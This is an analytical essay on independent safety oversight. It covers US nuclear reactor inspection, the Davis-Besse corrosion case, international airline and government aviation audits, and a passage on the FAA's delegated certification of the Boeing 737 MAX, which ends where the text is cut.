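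The NRC can order a shutdown whenever safety requires one, even if the plant hasn't reached column 5. It also publishes nearly everything except security details, so anyone can look up a reactor's column, but not its INPO grade. NRC (2026), its current manual for these assessments, requires an annual letter on each plant and some form of public event. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 and the other five were in the second.

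The Palo Verde station in Arizona moved through most of the columns in the table. In 2004 its staff realised that a stretch of pipe had been empty for years. After an accident, that pipe would have had to carry water to the emergency cooling pumps, and the air in it could have stopped them. The NRC sent a special inspection team, graded the finding yellow in 2005 and fined the owner, Arizona Public Service, $50,000. The yellow grade put all three reactors in column 3.

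The owner was slow to accept that it had a general problem. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), the owner blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies even as the extra inspections kept finding more problems. In 2006 an emergency diesel generator at the third reactor failed twice. The resulting white grade, on top of the unresolved yellow one, moved that reactor to column 4 in early 2007. The owner replaced the plant's senior managers, and a large NRC team examined the whole organisation.

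To leave column 4, a plant must convince the NRC that it has dealt with the original findings, and the NRC may continue some of the extra scrutiny for another year. Palo Verde returned to column 1 in 2009, about five years after the discovery of the empty pipe. The NRC had made a reluctant company change without closing the plant. But the plant's own staff had found the fault that started the process, after inspectors had overlooked it for years.

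### Fees that an operator cannot withhold

The nuclear industry pays for most of this oversight, because federal law requires the NRC to recover nearly all its budget, apart from items that Congress exempts, from the companies it regulates. The agency charges by the hour for particular inspections and reviews, at around $300 an hour in recent years, and adds an annual fee of about $5 million per reactor. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) refers to these charges as service fees and annual fees.

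A reactor owner pays the NRC for inspections but, unlike a company that hires its own auditor, cannot negotiate the scope of the work or choose or replace the inspectors. It owes the fees whether the inspectors praise or criticise it, and poor performance raises the bill because extra inspections take more hours. The fees don't go directly to the inspectors' budget, which Congress sets.

Government inspectors at reactors are protected from individual operators but exposed to politics. Aird reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not complete its baseline inspections for the year when the government shut down in late 2025 because Congress had not approved funding. The industry can also lobby for less inspection overall. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, recommended abolishing the NRC's regional offices, where the specialist inspectors are based, in *Accelerating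 NRC Reform* (2025). The president can also try to change who runs the agency, as Donald Trump did in June 2025 when he dismissed Hanson, one of the five commissioners.

### Davis-Besse

The water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor's lid, or head, is a dome of carbon steel with a thin stainless-steel lining. Dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head so that control rods can move in and out. If a nozzle cracks, water leaks out and evaporates, leaving the acid behind. Wet, concentrated boric acid corrodes carbon steel quickly.

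In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A crack that went all the way round could let the pressure shoot a nozzle out of the head, leaving a hole in the reactor. In August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their nozzles, and it wanted the plants at greatest risk to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse was one of those plants, but its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March 2002.

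The NRC's staff drafted an order that would have shut the reactor by 31 December. FirstEnergy argued that the risk was small and told the NRC that it had examined the reactor's head during earlier refuelling stops. It did not make clear that boric acid deposits had hidden much of the head. In late November the two sides agreed that the reactor would shut on 16 February 2002, nearly seven weeks later than the draft order required but six weeks earlier than FirstEnergy had planned. Until then, FirstEnergy would run the reactor at a slightly lower temperature and give operators extra training.

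The inspection found cracked nozzles, as the NRC had feared. Then, in early March, a nozzle that workers were repairing tipped sideways because acid had dissolved the steel around it, leaving a cavity roughly seven inches long and up to five inches wide. Only the stainless-steel lining, about a third of an inch thick, remained at the bottom. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, but it had been holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

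If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out, and the reactor's safety would have depended on the emergency pumps. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6-in-1,000 chance of core damage over a year, above the 1-in-1,000 threshold for what it calls a "significant precursor".

#### What the inspectors had seen

There had been plenty of signs. When the plant stopped to refuel in April 2000, its engineers photographed rust-coloured deposits that had flowed down from the head. The company described them in an internal report available to the resident inspectors, who did not follow it up. The inspectors also knew that rust was clogging the filters of radiation monitors and that staff repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers. Plants of this type often had small leaks from fittings above the head, which offered a harmless explanation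 for each sign.

The performance indicators did not help either. One of them compares leakage with the legal limit, which at Davis-Besse was one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. The plant was leaking a fraction of that, so its grade was green. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and gave it only ordinary inspection, which reduced the chance of finding out that the rating was wrong.

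INPO's evaluators also visited the plant during those years, but their reports are confidential, so it is unclear whether they noticed the deposits or pressed the company about them. The company still did not clean and inspect the reactor head in time. After the discovery, INPO told its members to study the case and examine their own safety cultures, which suggests that it saw a management failure as well as a metallurgical one.

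#### Inquiries and penalties

An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable, and that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. That December the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the reactor run into February in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended his staff's technical judgement. The agency had weakened its case by waiting until December 2002 to set out in writing its reasons for allowing the delay.

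GAO reviewed the case in 2004 and agreed that the NRC should have noticed the corrosion. It also criticised the agency for lacking clear guidance on when to order a shutdown.

FirstEnergy paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine in 2005, the largest the agency had ever imposed. In 2006 it paid another $28 million in a deal to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees over the false information and acquitted a contractor. The plant had also been closed for two years, which cost roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement power. The penalties came to about a twentieth of that, so the outage was probably a much stronger lesson for other operators.

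#### Why access and authority were not enough

The residents had a legal right to look at the head whenever the plant was shut and conditions allowed, but they had no reason to. A resident covers a whole power station by checking samples of it according to set procedures, and in 2000 those procedures did not direct attention to boric acid on the head. Better access would not have changed this. Someone who knew how fast the acid could eat steel, and who saw the photograph, the filters and the air coolers together, might well have asked to see the bare metal.

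The NRC's power to order a shutdown failed for a different reason. By November 2001 its staff suspected a danger and had drafted a shutdown order. But only FirstEnergy had detailed evidence about the head, and the evidence it supplied was misleading. The staff also had to defend a probability of danger against the certain, easily calculated cost of closing early. It would have been safer to make the company either prove that the nozzles were sound or shut the reactor and inspect them.

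The NRC deserves some credit. It had asked for the inspection that led to the discovery, and it got the reactor closed six weeks before FirstEnergy wanted. Without that pressure, the acid would have had longer to corrode what was left of the head. But the NRC was looking for cracks in the nozzles, and it found the cavity largely by luck.

### Fewer hours of inspection since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already asked the agency to make its inspections more efficient. In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to check the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, instead of aiming for an average number as they had before.

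In February 2026 the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed much larger cuts. Baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site would fall by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Emergency preparedness would fall from 144 hours to 63, and security from 287 to 149. The NRC staff kept at least two resident inspectors at every site and planned to give them some of the work that visiting specialists had done.

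The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March, with changes set out in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to end, but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. They cut engineering inspections further than the staff had asked. These had averaged 280 hours a year, and the staff proposed an annual inspection of 175 hours. The commissioners decided to hold it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, almost 80 per cent less than before.

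Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. Operators will run these drills while the NRC observes.

The NRC has also raised the threshold for documenting a finding. Under the approved criteria, a problem must have had some actual impact, such as disabling a piece of safety equipment. A problem that only reduces a safety margin will normally count as minor. Operators must still correct minor violations, but the public will read about fewer of them. An NRC staff member formally disagreed with the new threshold, and the agency has not published the objection.

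#### The case for the cuts

Supporters argue that reactors have become safer while inspection has hardly changed. According to the staff paper, events that could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. Baseline inspection fell by only 7 per cent over the same period. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) that the changes "right-size" oversight and let everyone focus on what matters most. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, and Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, both nominated by President Biden, also voted in favour, so support extended beyond Trump's appointees.

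Some inspections seem to have produced little for the time they took. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants fix their own problems. Only 12 were white, and all of those came from resident inspectors and individual specialists doing more routine work, not from the large visiting teams. This is a decent argument for spending inspection hours differently, but a weaker one for cutting so many of them.

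#### The case against

According to the staff paper itself, inspectors may miss hidden faults and be slower to notice early signs of decline without large teams that study a plant's design in depth. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and said some of it was significant for safety.

The safety record also supports the cuts less than it first appears to. Reactors improved while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year, so the trend cannot show how safe they would be with 1,245. Not every trend is good, either, as the NRC counted 16 potential accident precursors involving emergency diesel generators in the three years to 2024, which ties the record for a three-year period.

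Some details of the changes look worrying in light of Davis-Besse. The staff recommended spending fewer hours on boric acid corrosion, citing a survey and the industry's performance. The plant's warning signs in 2000 and 2001, such as clogged filters and unexplained deposits, had not yet disabled any safety equipment, so under the new threshold an inspector would probably have had to treat them as minor unless she could show the underlying problem. The resident inspectors missed the significance of these signs under the old rules too, so keeping those rules would not guarantee that similar signs are understood. But inspectors with less time and a higher threshold would have less reason to keep asking about them.

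In a letter dated 18 September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee counted 27 sets of new rules under the executive order and questioned whether the NRC has evaluated their combined effect on safety and independent oversight. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a further proposal to rewrite the rules on licensing and oversight. The commissioners also want inspectors to be able to help review licence applications as the agency shifts resources from oversight to licensing. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, released in September 2026, notes that the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors.

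The NRC plans to assess the new inspection programme by December 2028 and then review its agreement with INPO. It can restore inspections sooner if safety performance declines significantly. That safeguard should work for problems that show up in the figures, such as a rise in emergency shutdowns. At Davis-Besse, the figures stayed green until a nozzle tipped over, so the safeguard would have done little there.

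## Safety audits of airlines and of national aviation authorities

Nuclear utilities inspect one another because an accident at one plant hurts them all. Airlines also have a more direct reason, because under code-share agreements they sell seats on one another's flights as if the flights were their own. A passenger who books with Delta in Atlanta may cross the Pacific on a Korean Air plane whose pilots hold South Korean licences. If that plane crashed, Delta would have sold tickets to some of the people on board.

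Delta can examine Korean Air before selling seats on its flights. But Delta also depends on South Korea's inspectors, who can see far more of the airline than a visiting team can, and on what the pilots do when nobody is testing them. Since the 1990s the industry has developed separate audits of airlines, governments and ordinary flights, none of which gives the auditor the power to ground an aircraft.

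### Korean Air and its partners

In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. American investigators concluded that the captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach and that the other two crew members had not monitored him effectively. They named his fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing causes. They also criticised South Korea's regulator for overseeing the airline poorly, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for deliberately restricting a system at Guam that could have warned controllers that the plane was too low.

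The junior crew members failed to challenge their captain in time, and the investigators pointed to poor training as one reason. Popular retellings often blame a Korean habit of deferring to rank, but American airlines had started teaching crews to speak up in the 1980s, after similar failures in their own cockpits.

In April 1999, a Korean Air freighter crashed in Shanghai and killed eight people. Delta suspended its code-share with Korean Air within days, and other partner airlines did the same. South Korea's president publicly attacked the company's management, and its chairman stepped down. In December, another Korean Air freighter crashed near London's Stansted airport, killing the crew of four.

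In 2000 Korean Air put an outsider, the former Delta executive David Greenberg, in charge of flight operations, and it brought in an American contractor to train its pilots. It also had to satisfy Delta that it had improved, because the US government began that year to require American airlines to audit their foreign code-share partners. Delta had resumed the code-share by 2002.

The airline's own efforts were not enough to win back its partners. In August 2001 the FAA ruled that South Korea's government did not meet international standards for overseeing airlines. Until the FAA reversed this ruling in December, Korean carriers could not add flights to the United States, and American airlines could not sell seats on Korean planes under their own flight numbers.

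Korean Air had no fatal accidents for more than twenty years after the Stansted crash. It is hard to say how much its partners contributed, because the airline changed its managers and training at about the same time and was under heavy political pressure. But the partners could act more easily than a regulator can. Delta needed only to stop selling seats on Korean Air's flights, while the NRC's staff had to defend a shutdown order at Davis-Besse with estimates of danger.

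### One audit for all partners

If ten airlines all share flights with one another and each audits the other nine, they need 90 audits. If they all accept one common audit of each airline, they need ten. The airlines' trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), therefore created the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. According to Ready for Takeoff, an aviation podcast, regulators from the United States, Canada, Australia and Europe helped develop the standards.

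The standards cover the airline's management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin, ground handling, cargo and security. An auditor checks whether the airline has a required procedure in its manuals and whether its staff follow it. For example, an airline may postpone the repair of a minor fault if it records the fault and sets a deadline. The auditor would read the rule in the maintenance manual, then check the records for overdue repairs and ask mechanics how they keep track of postponed repairs.

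If the airline does not meet a mandatory standard, the auditor records a finding, and the airline must write a plan to correct it. If the airline does not follow a recommended practice, the auditor records only an observation, which the airline may leave as it is. According to the aviation reference article *IATA Operational Safety Audit*, the auditors verify that the airline has carried out its plan, and the final report records that every finding has been closed. The airline then goes on a public registry, and normally needs another audit within two years to stay there.

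Most of the auditors have worked for private firms that IATA accredits. The airline traditionally chose and paid one of these firms but could not choose the standard. IATA checks the reports and has since taken over some of the auditing. Under its *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)*, the accredited firms conduct standard audits, while IATA conducts an airline's first audit and "risk-based" audits, which concentrate on the areas that matter most for that airline.

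The public can look up whether an airline is on the registry but cannot read what the auditors found. The airline owns the report and decides whether to release it when a prospective partner asks IATA for a copy. An airline that wants a code-share has a strong reason to agree, so the partner probably gets to read the report, but passengers have no such leverage.

#### How the audit became a condition of business

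No international law required airlines to join IOSA. It first appealed to them because an airline with many partners could show them all the same report. The FAA also came to accept IOSA as a basis for the audits American airlines had to conduct of their foreign partners. A foreign airline that wanted to share flights with an American carrier could still refuse IOSA, but would then have to arrange a separate review.

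IATA's members later made the audit a condition of membership, as The Art of Service's *IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) Standards Manual*, a guide for compliance staff, notes. IATA (2026) reports that every member it can audit is now on the registry. Its roughly 370 members carry about 85 per cent of the world's air traffic, so an airline outside the registry has few potential large partners that have not been audited.

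American nuclear utilities face similar pressure, because they would struggle to find insurance if they left INPO. But a utility can sell electricity without help from other utilities, while an international airline needs other airlines to bring it passengers, and those airlines can set conditions. An airline that flies only domestic routes depends on other airlines much less, so it is under little pressure to pass an IOSA audit.

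### Accident rates on and off the registry

According to IATA, airlines on its registry of audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. In the executive summary of its safety report, IATA presents this gap as evidence that its audit and similar frameworks are effective.

Most of these accidents killed nobody, and only eight of the 51 in 2025 were fatal. IATA's count includes serious damage to an aircraft, and the most common events that year were scraped tails, landing-gear trouble, planes leaving the runway and damage on the ground. Fatal accidents are so rare that comparisons between groups of airlines change from year to year. In 2024 IATA's members had a slightly higher fatality risk than the industry as a whole, at 0.08 per million flights against 0.06, but in 2025 their risk was much lower than the industry's.

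The gap in the overall accident rate is large, but audited and unaudited airlines probably differ in many other ways, including the kind of aircraft they fly. Turboprops, which mostly serve short routes and small airports, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, while jets had 1.03. If turboprops made a third of the flights at unaudited airlines and 3 per cent of those at audited ones, the unaudited airlines would have about 2.0 accidents per million flights and the audited ones 1.1, even if the audit had no effect.

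Accident rates also vary by region. Airlines registered in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights, nearly fifty times the rate in North Asia. Some of the causes lie outside an airline's control, so auditing the airline cannot remove them. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of the year's accidents, for instance through rigid obstacles near runways.

Airlines also choose whether to apply, and one that expects to fail may never do so. An airline that cannot fix the problems auditors find does not get onto the registry. Registered airlines could therefore have a better safety record than the rest of the industry even if IOSA improved none of them. The registry would still help Delta, which mainly needs to know which partners to avoid, but the better record would not show that a government could make dangerous airlines safe by forcing them through the same audit.

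Audited airlines that do not belong to IATA offer a rough check. In its full report for 2025, IATA (2026) counts 30 accidents at registered (audited) airlines and 21 at its own members, so about nine were at registered non-members. IATA's published rates imply that these non-members made only one to two million flights. Their accident rate was therefore roughly five to eight per million flights, higher than the rate for unaudited airlines. But the same subtraction gives only one accident in each of the two previous years, so 2025 may have been bad luck.

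A better test than the annual rates would follow airlines from before their first audit to some years after it, and compare them with similar airlines that joined later. IOSA plausibly makes airlines somewhat safer, because they have to correct real faults to stay on the registry, but it probably accounts for much less than the whole gap.

### The UN agency that audits governments

IOSA's auditors visit an airline only briefly, while the government that certified the airline can inspect it all year and ground it. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, countries generally accept one another's certificates for aircraft and pilots. If one government certifies an airline carelessly, other countries' passengers and airports share the risk.

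The treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. For decades ICAO had no way of checking that governments enforced them. ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* traces the audits to a 1992 resolution in which member states noted that some governments might have difficulty overseeing their airlines.

#### From volunteers to everyone

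In 1995 ICAO's governing council approved a voluntary programme of assessments, which began in March 1996 and relied on donations from member states. The assessments covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) says that only the assessed government received the full report, while other governments got a summary.

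ICAO carried out 67 of these assessments within two years and found problems with oversight around the world. The governments it assessed had volunteered, and there was little reason to think that the others were doing better. According to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, the heads of the national aviation authorities met in 1997 and made 38 recommendations, including a mandatory programme that ICAO would fund from its regular budget and run with the same criteria for every country.

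The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) started on 1 January 1999. ICAO calls it mandatory, but each government must still consent by signing an agreement, whose wording it cannot change, to open its records, offices and restricted areas to the auditors. Flight International reported that some governments initially refused to recognise ICAO's mandate because they saw the audits as infringing their sovereignty. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or related reviews in 187 of its 193 member states.

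Equal treatment probably made the audits easier to accept, because no government had to admit that it was a special case. Governments also could not avoid outside judgement by refusing an ICAO audit, because the FAA had been assessing foreign aviation authorities since 1992 and restricting the airlines of countries that failed. Airlines had little say in these assessments but good reason to want their government to pass. South Korea's carriers were restricted in 2001 after their country failed.

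#### How an audit works

The auditors work through a list of questions about the country's laws, its aviation authority, the training of its inspectors and what those inspectors do. The edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. Some do not apply to every country. For example, many countries do not build aircraft. A government's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which its answers satisfy the auditors.

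The government has to provide the evidence. If it cannot show that its inspectors visit airlines regularly, the auditors normally record a deficiency, even without proof that the visits did not happen.

Under the 2011 manual, ICAO decides the scope of an audit and gives the government at least 120 days' notice. It sends a draft report within 90 days of the visit, and the government has 45 days to comment and must also submit a plan for correcting the deficiencies. The notice gives an authority time to tidy its files, but it helps less if the authority has too few inspectors, because training them takes longer.

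Since 2013 ICAO has also monitored governments between visits, using documents they submit online. It chooses which countries to visit partly by risk, so a country with growing traffic and unresolved deficiencies can expect more attention. But ICAO postponed ten visits and other reviews planned for 2022 to 2024 because governments asked it to.

#### Publishing the results

ICAO widened access to its audit results in stages. From 1999 every member state could see a summary of each audit, and when the audits expanded to all the safety standards in 2005, member states gained access to the full reports. In 2006 the heads of the aviation authorities agreed to let the public see audit results (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). Publishing at least a summary became compulsory in March 2008.

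Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that by July 2008 ICAO's website had older results for 162 countries, in varying detail. For example, Italy had published its full report from the earlier round of audits, while Norway had published only an executive summary.

ICAO believes that openness makes governments fix problems faster, while INPO defends secrecy. Both could be right, because INPO depends on confidential conversations, whereas ICAO asks for laws, staffing records and inspection reports that a government should have anyway.

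#### Significant safety concerns

ICAO has a faster procedure for the most serious cases. It declares a "significant safety concern" when a government lets an airline or other certificate holder keep using its certificate without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The audit team's leader tells the government at once. A committee at ICAO's headquarters then reviews the evidence, and if it agrees, ICAO sets a short deadline. If the government misses the deadline, ICAO informs all its member states. It now also lists the countries concerned on a public web page.

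Other governments impose the consequences. In June 2015 ICAO red-flagged Thailand after the Thai regulator missed its deadline. Thai airlines could continue their existing services but could not add international routes, as The National's *Thai airlines to boost flights after removal of safety concerns* reports. The FAA then took its own action against Thailand, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017).

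Thailand brought in experts from Britain, France, Japan and the European Union and began recertifying its airlines. According to the country's aviation authority, CAAT, 11 airlines had new certificates by the time ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, and others were still being recertified. Shares in Thai Airways rose sharply on the news. The regulator's failings had deprived the airlines of more than two years of growth on new routes, which must have given them a strong interest in having a competent regulator.

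The list can be harsh on a careful airline in a badly supervised country, and ICAO warns that a significant safety concern does not necessarily mean any particular airline is unsafe. But a foreign government has few ways to tell careful airlines from others when it cannot trust their certificates. The procedure is still in use. Zimbabwe resolved a concern about its air navigation services in August 2026, according to ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

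A government can stay off the list and still have serious problems. The Air Current reported that ICAO audited the FAA and found no significant safety concern while American lawmakers were criticising the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Boeing staff had acted on the FAA's behalf in certifying the 737 MAX.

#### What 25 years of audits have achieved

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier. Governments score highest on passing aviation laws (78.3 per cent) and lowest on resolving the safety problems they find (57.1 per cent). In western and central Africa, the two figures are 82.6 and 35.7 per cent. An audit can prompt a government to pass a law fairly quickly, but paying and keeping enough good inspectors to enforce it is much harder.

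Countries can also lose the progress they make. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries, scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes the overall gain of five points as a sign that the audits work. But good results evidently do not last by themselves, so the evidence is stronger for repeating the audits than for the claim that each one leaves a country better off.

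ICAO also compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number expected if the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years had continued. The actual number is well below the expected one. But aviation was already becoming safer before 1999, and aircraft have improved since then. ICAO accepts that technology and other measures contributed, and its comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the audits.

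### Observers on ordinary flights

Airlines test their pilots in simulators and on "line checks", in which an examiner rides along and grades the crew. Pilots naturally follow procedures when an examiner is watching. By 1994 Delta had introduced a new course on teamwork in the cockpit and wanted to know whether pilots used what they had learned. Its managers did not think they could find this out from line checks, so they asked psychologists at the University of Texas for help.

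*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes what followed. Observers from the airline and the university sat in the jump seat, the cockpit's spare seat, on more than 450 scheduled flights within three months. Delta told the pilots in a letter that the observations were not checks and that all the data would go straight to the university. Other airlines copied the idea. In 1996 the Texas team and Continental Airlines broadened the observations beyond teamwork to cover errors in general and the difficulties crews face, and the broader version became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA).

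#### What the observers write down

An observer records "threats", which are difficulties the crew did not cause, such as a storm or a faulty instrument. She also records the crew's errors and what happened next. For example, if a controller changes the runway shortly before landing and the first officer enters the wrong one in the flight computer, the late change is a threat and the wrong entry is an error. If the captain notices and corrects the error, she records that too. If nobody notices and the plane starts to turn the wrong way, she records an "undesired aircraft state", which is a step closer to an accident.

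Writing up one flight can take three or four hours. The observer leaves out names, dates and flight numbers. Afterwards, representatives of the airline go through the data with an analyst to remove mistakes, such as an "error" that broke no written procedure. This review also makes it harder for managers to dismiss unwelcome results.

Incident reports would miss many common shortcuts, because pilots tend to report events that seem unusual, and a shortcut that everyone takes no longer does. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002) calls this the "normalization of deviance". Shortcuts can matter even when they look harmless. By 2013, observers had watched more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. Werfelman (2013) reports that crews who deliberately broke a procedure were two to three times as likely to make other errors or to handle threats badly. The rule-breaking may not have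 caused the other errors, since careless crews may do more of both.

#### The promise not to punish

The method depends on pilots behaving normally in front of an observer. Before the audit starts, the airline and the pilots' union sign an agreement that the data will be anonymous and that the airline will not use the data to discipline anyone. Every pilot gets a copy. A crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and if many crews refuse, the airline should stop the audit, because the pilots evidently do not trust it.

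Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline, and both the management and the union must approve them. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that the method's developers set up to run the audits, usually adds two or three retired pilots who have observed at other airlines. The audit is therefore only partly an outside review. The Collaborative works only with airlines that have signed the agreement. By 2003, after more than 2,200 observed flights, it knew of no airline that had punished a pilot because of an observation.

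The promise means that a manager cannot find out which captain skipped a checklist, so the airline cannot retrain that captain afterwards. Observers may still speak up if they see a danger during the flight, and their training covers when to do so. Airlines accept this limitation because they still have line checks for judging individuals. LOSA can show them, for example, that one crew in five skips the same checklist, which suggests a problem with the checklist or the training.

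#### Continental's repeat audit

Continental used its 1996 results to choose what to change, and trained all its pilots to catch and correct errors. When it repeated the audit in 2000, pilots were using checklists considerably better, and the number of "non-conforming" approaches had fallen by 70 per cent. On such an approach the plane is, for instance, too fast or too high shortly before landing, and the crew should normally break off and try again.

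These figures come from Don Gunther, who managed Continental's training in human factors and so had a stake in its success. They include no comparison with an airline that had not changed its training, and other things may have changed at Continental in those four years. Some pilots may have flown more carefully with an observer present, but this would have affected both audits, so it cannot easily explain the improvement. The result is decent evidence that pilots flew better approaches, but weaker evidence about accidents, which are too rare for one airline to measure over four years.

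#### Why airlines volunteered

Delta and Continental did this because they wanted information they could not get another way, not because a partner or regulator forced them. They kept control of the results. ICAO endorsed the method in 1999 and promoted it to other airlines, and the FAA published guidance on it in 2006. Participating airlines can also compare their results with those of other airlines, whose names the Collaborative removes.

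No outsider can make an airline act on what it learns from LOSA. Klinect and colleagues compare the audit to a cholesterol test, after which the patient may change his diet or carry on as before. This freedom makes LOSA easy for managers to accept, but it also means the airlines most likely to volunteer are those that already want to improve. Korean Air might have learned a great deal from LOSA in the late 1990s, but it was the loss of its partners that forced it to change.

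## Boeing staff acting for the regulator: the 737 MAX

An airline can pass every audit and still fly an unsafe aircraft, because its auditors take the aircraft's design as given. In the United States, the FAA must approve a design before airlines can fly the aircraft, but the manufacturer's own employees make most of the safety findings behind that approval on the FAA's behalf. This is usually called delegated certification.

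The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in this way in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The most detailed public account of the approval is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It harshly criticises both Boeing and the FAA, but it is still a strong source on what happened because it quotes Boeing's internal emails and meeting notes at length. It also draws on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned to examine the approval.

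### Why the FAA relies on Boeing's employees

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. An airliner has to comply with many rules, and the people who understand its systems best are usually the engineers who built them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff to cover five families of airliners. They included 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. Boeing had about 1,500 employees authorised to act for the FAA. To replace them, the agency would have had to hire hundreds of engineers and teach them Boeing's aircraft.

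Under the current system, the FAA gives a company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company then sets up a unit of employees, who were called authorised representatives at the time of the MAX. Boeing's designers have to show that a system meets the rules, for example with a flight test or an analysis of what happens if a part fails. A representative reviews this evidence and, if satisfied, makes the official finding that the system complies.

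The FAA is supposed to delegate routine, low-risk matters and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. It divides the work into certification plans, each covering one part of the aircraft, and decides what to delegate. It can delegate more as the project goes on. The FAA issues the final certificate and remains responsible for it.

The representatives used to work more closely with the FAA. Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers, who worked for a manufacturer or as independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA created the ODA system in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. The new system let experienced companies such as Boeing appoint their own representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing also paid and supervised its representatives, and put managers and advisers between them and the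 agency's specialists.

The FAA wanted fewer queries from individual engineers so that its staff could focus on more important work. But the change also made it harder for a worried representative to reach the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

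### How MCAS passed through the process

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled close to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the plane was pitched up too steeply. It used only one sensor to detect this, although the plane had two.

#### What Boeing told the FAA

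Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training, so a prominent new system was a commercial problem. In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. They asked an authorised representative whether this was acceptable, and the representative said it was.

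Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, sometimes expressly as new, and the committee accepts that it did so in some communications. But the FAA did not single MCAS out for closer study. FAA staff and Boeing produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS. The technical review concluded that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the control pilots use to raise the nose.

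The FAA also lacked an important test result. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without reason, and he judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would react much faster. Several representatives knew about the result but didn't report it, and no rule specifically required them to.

#### The late change

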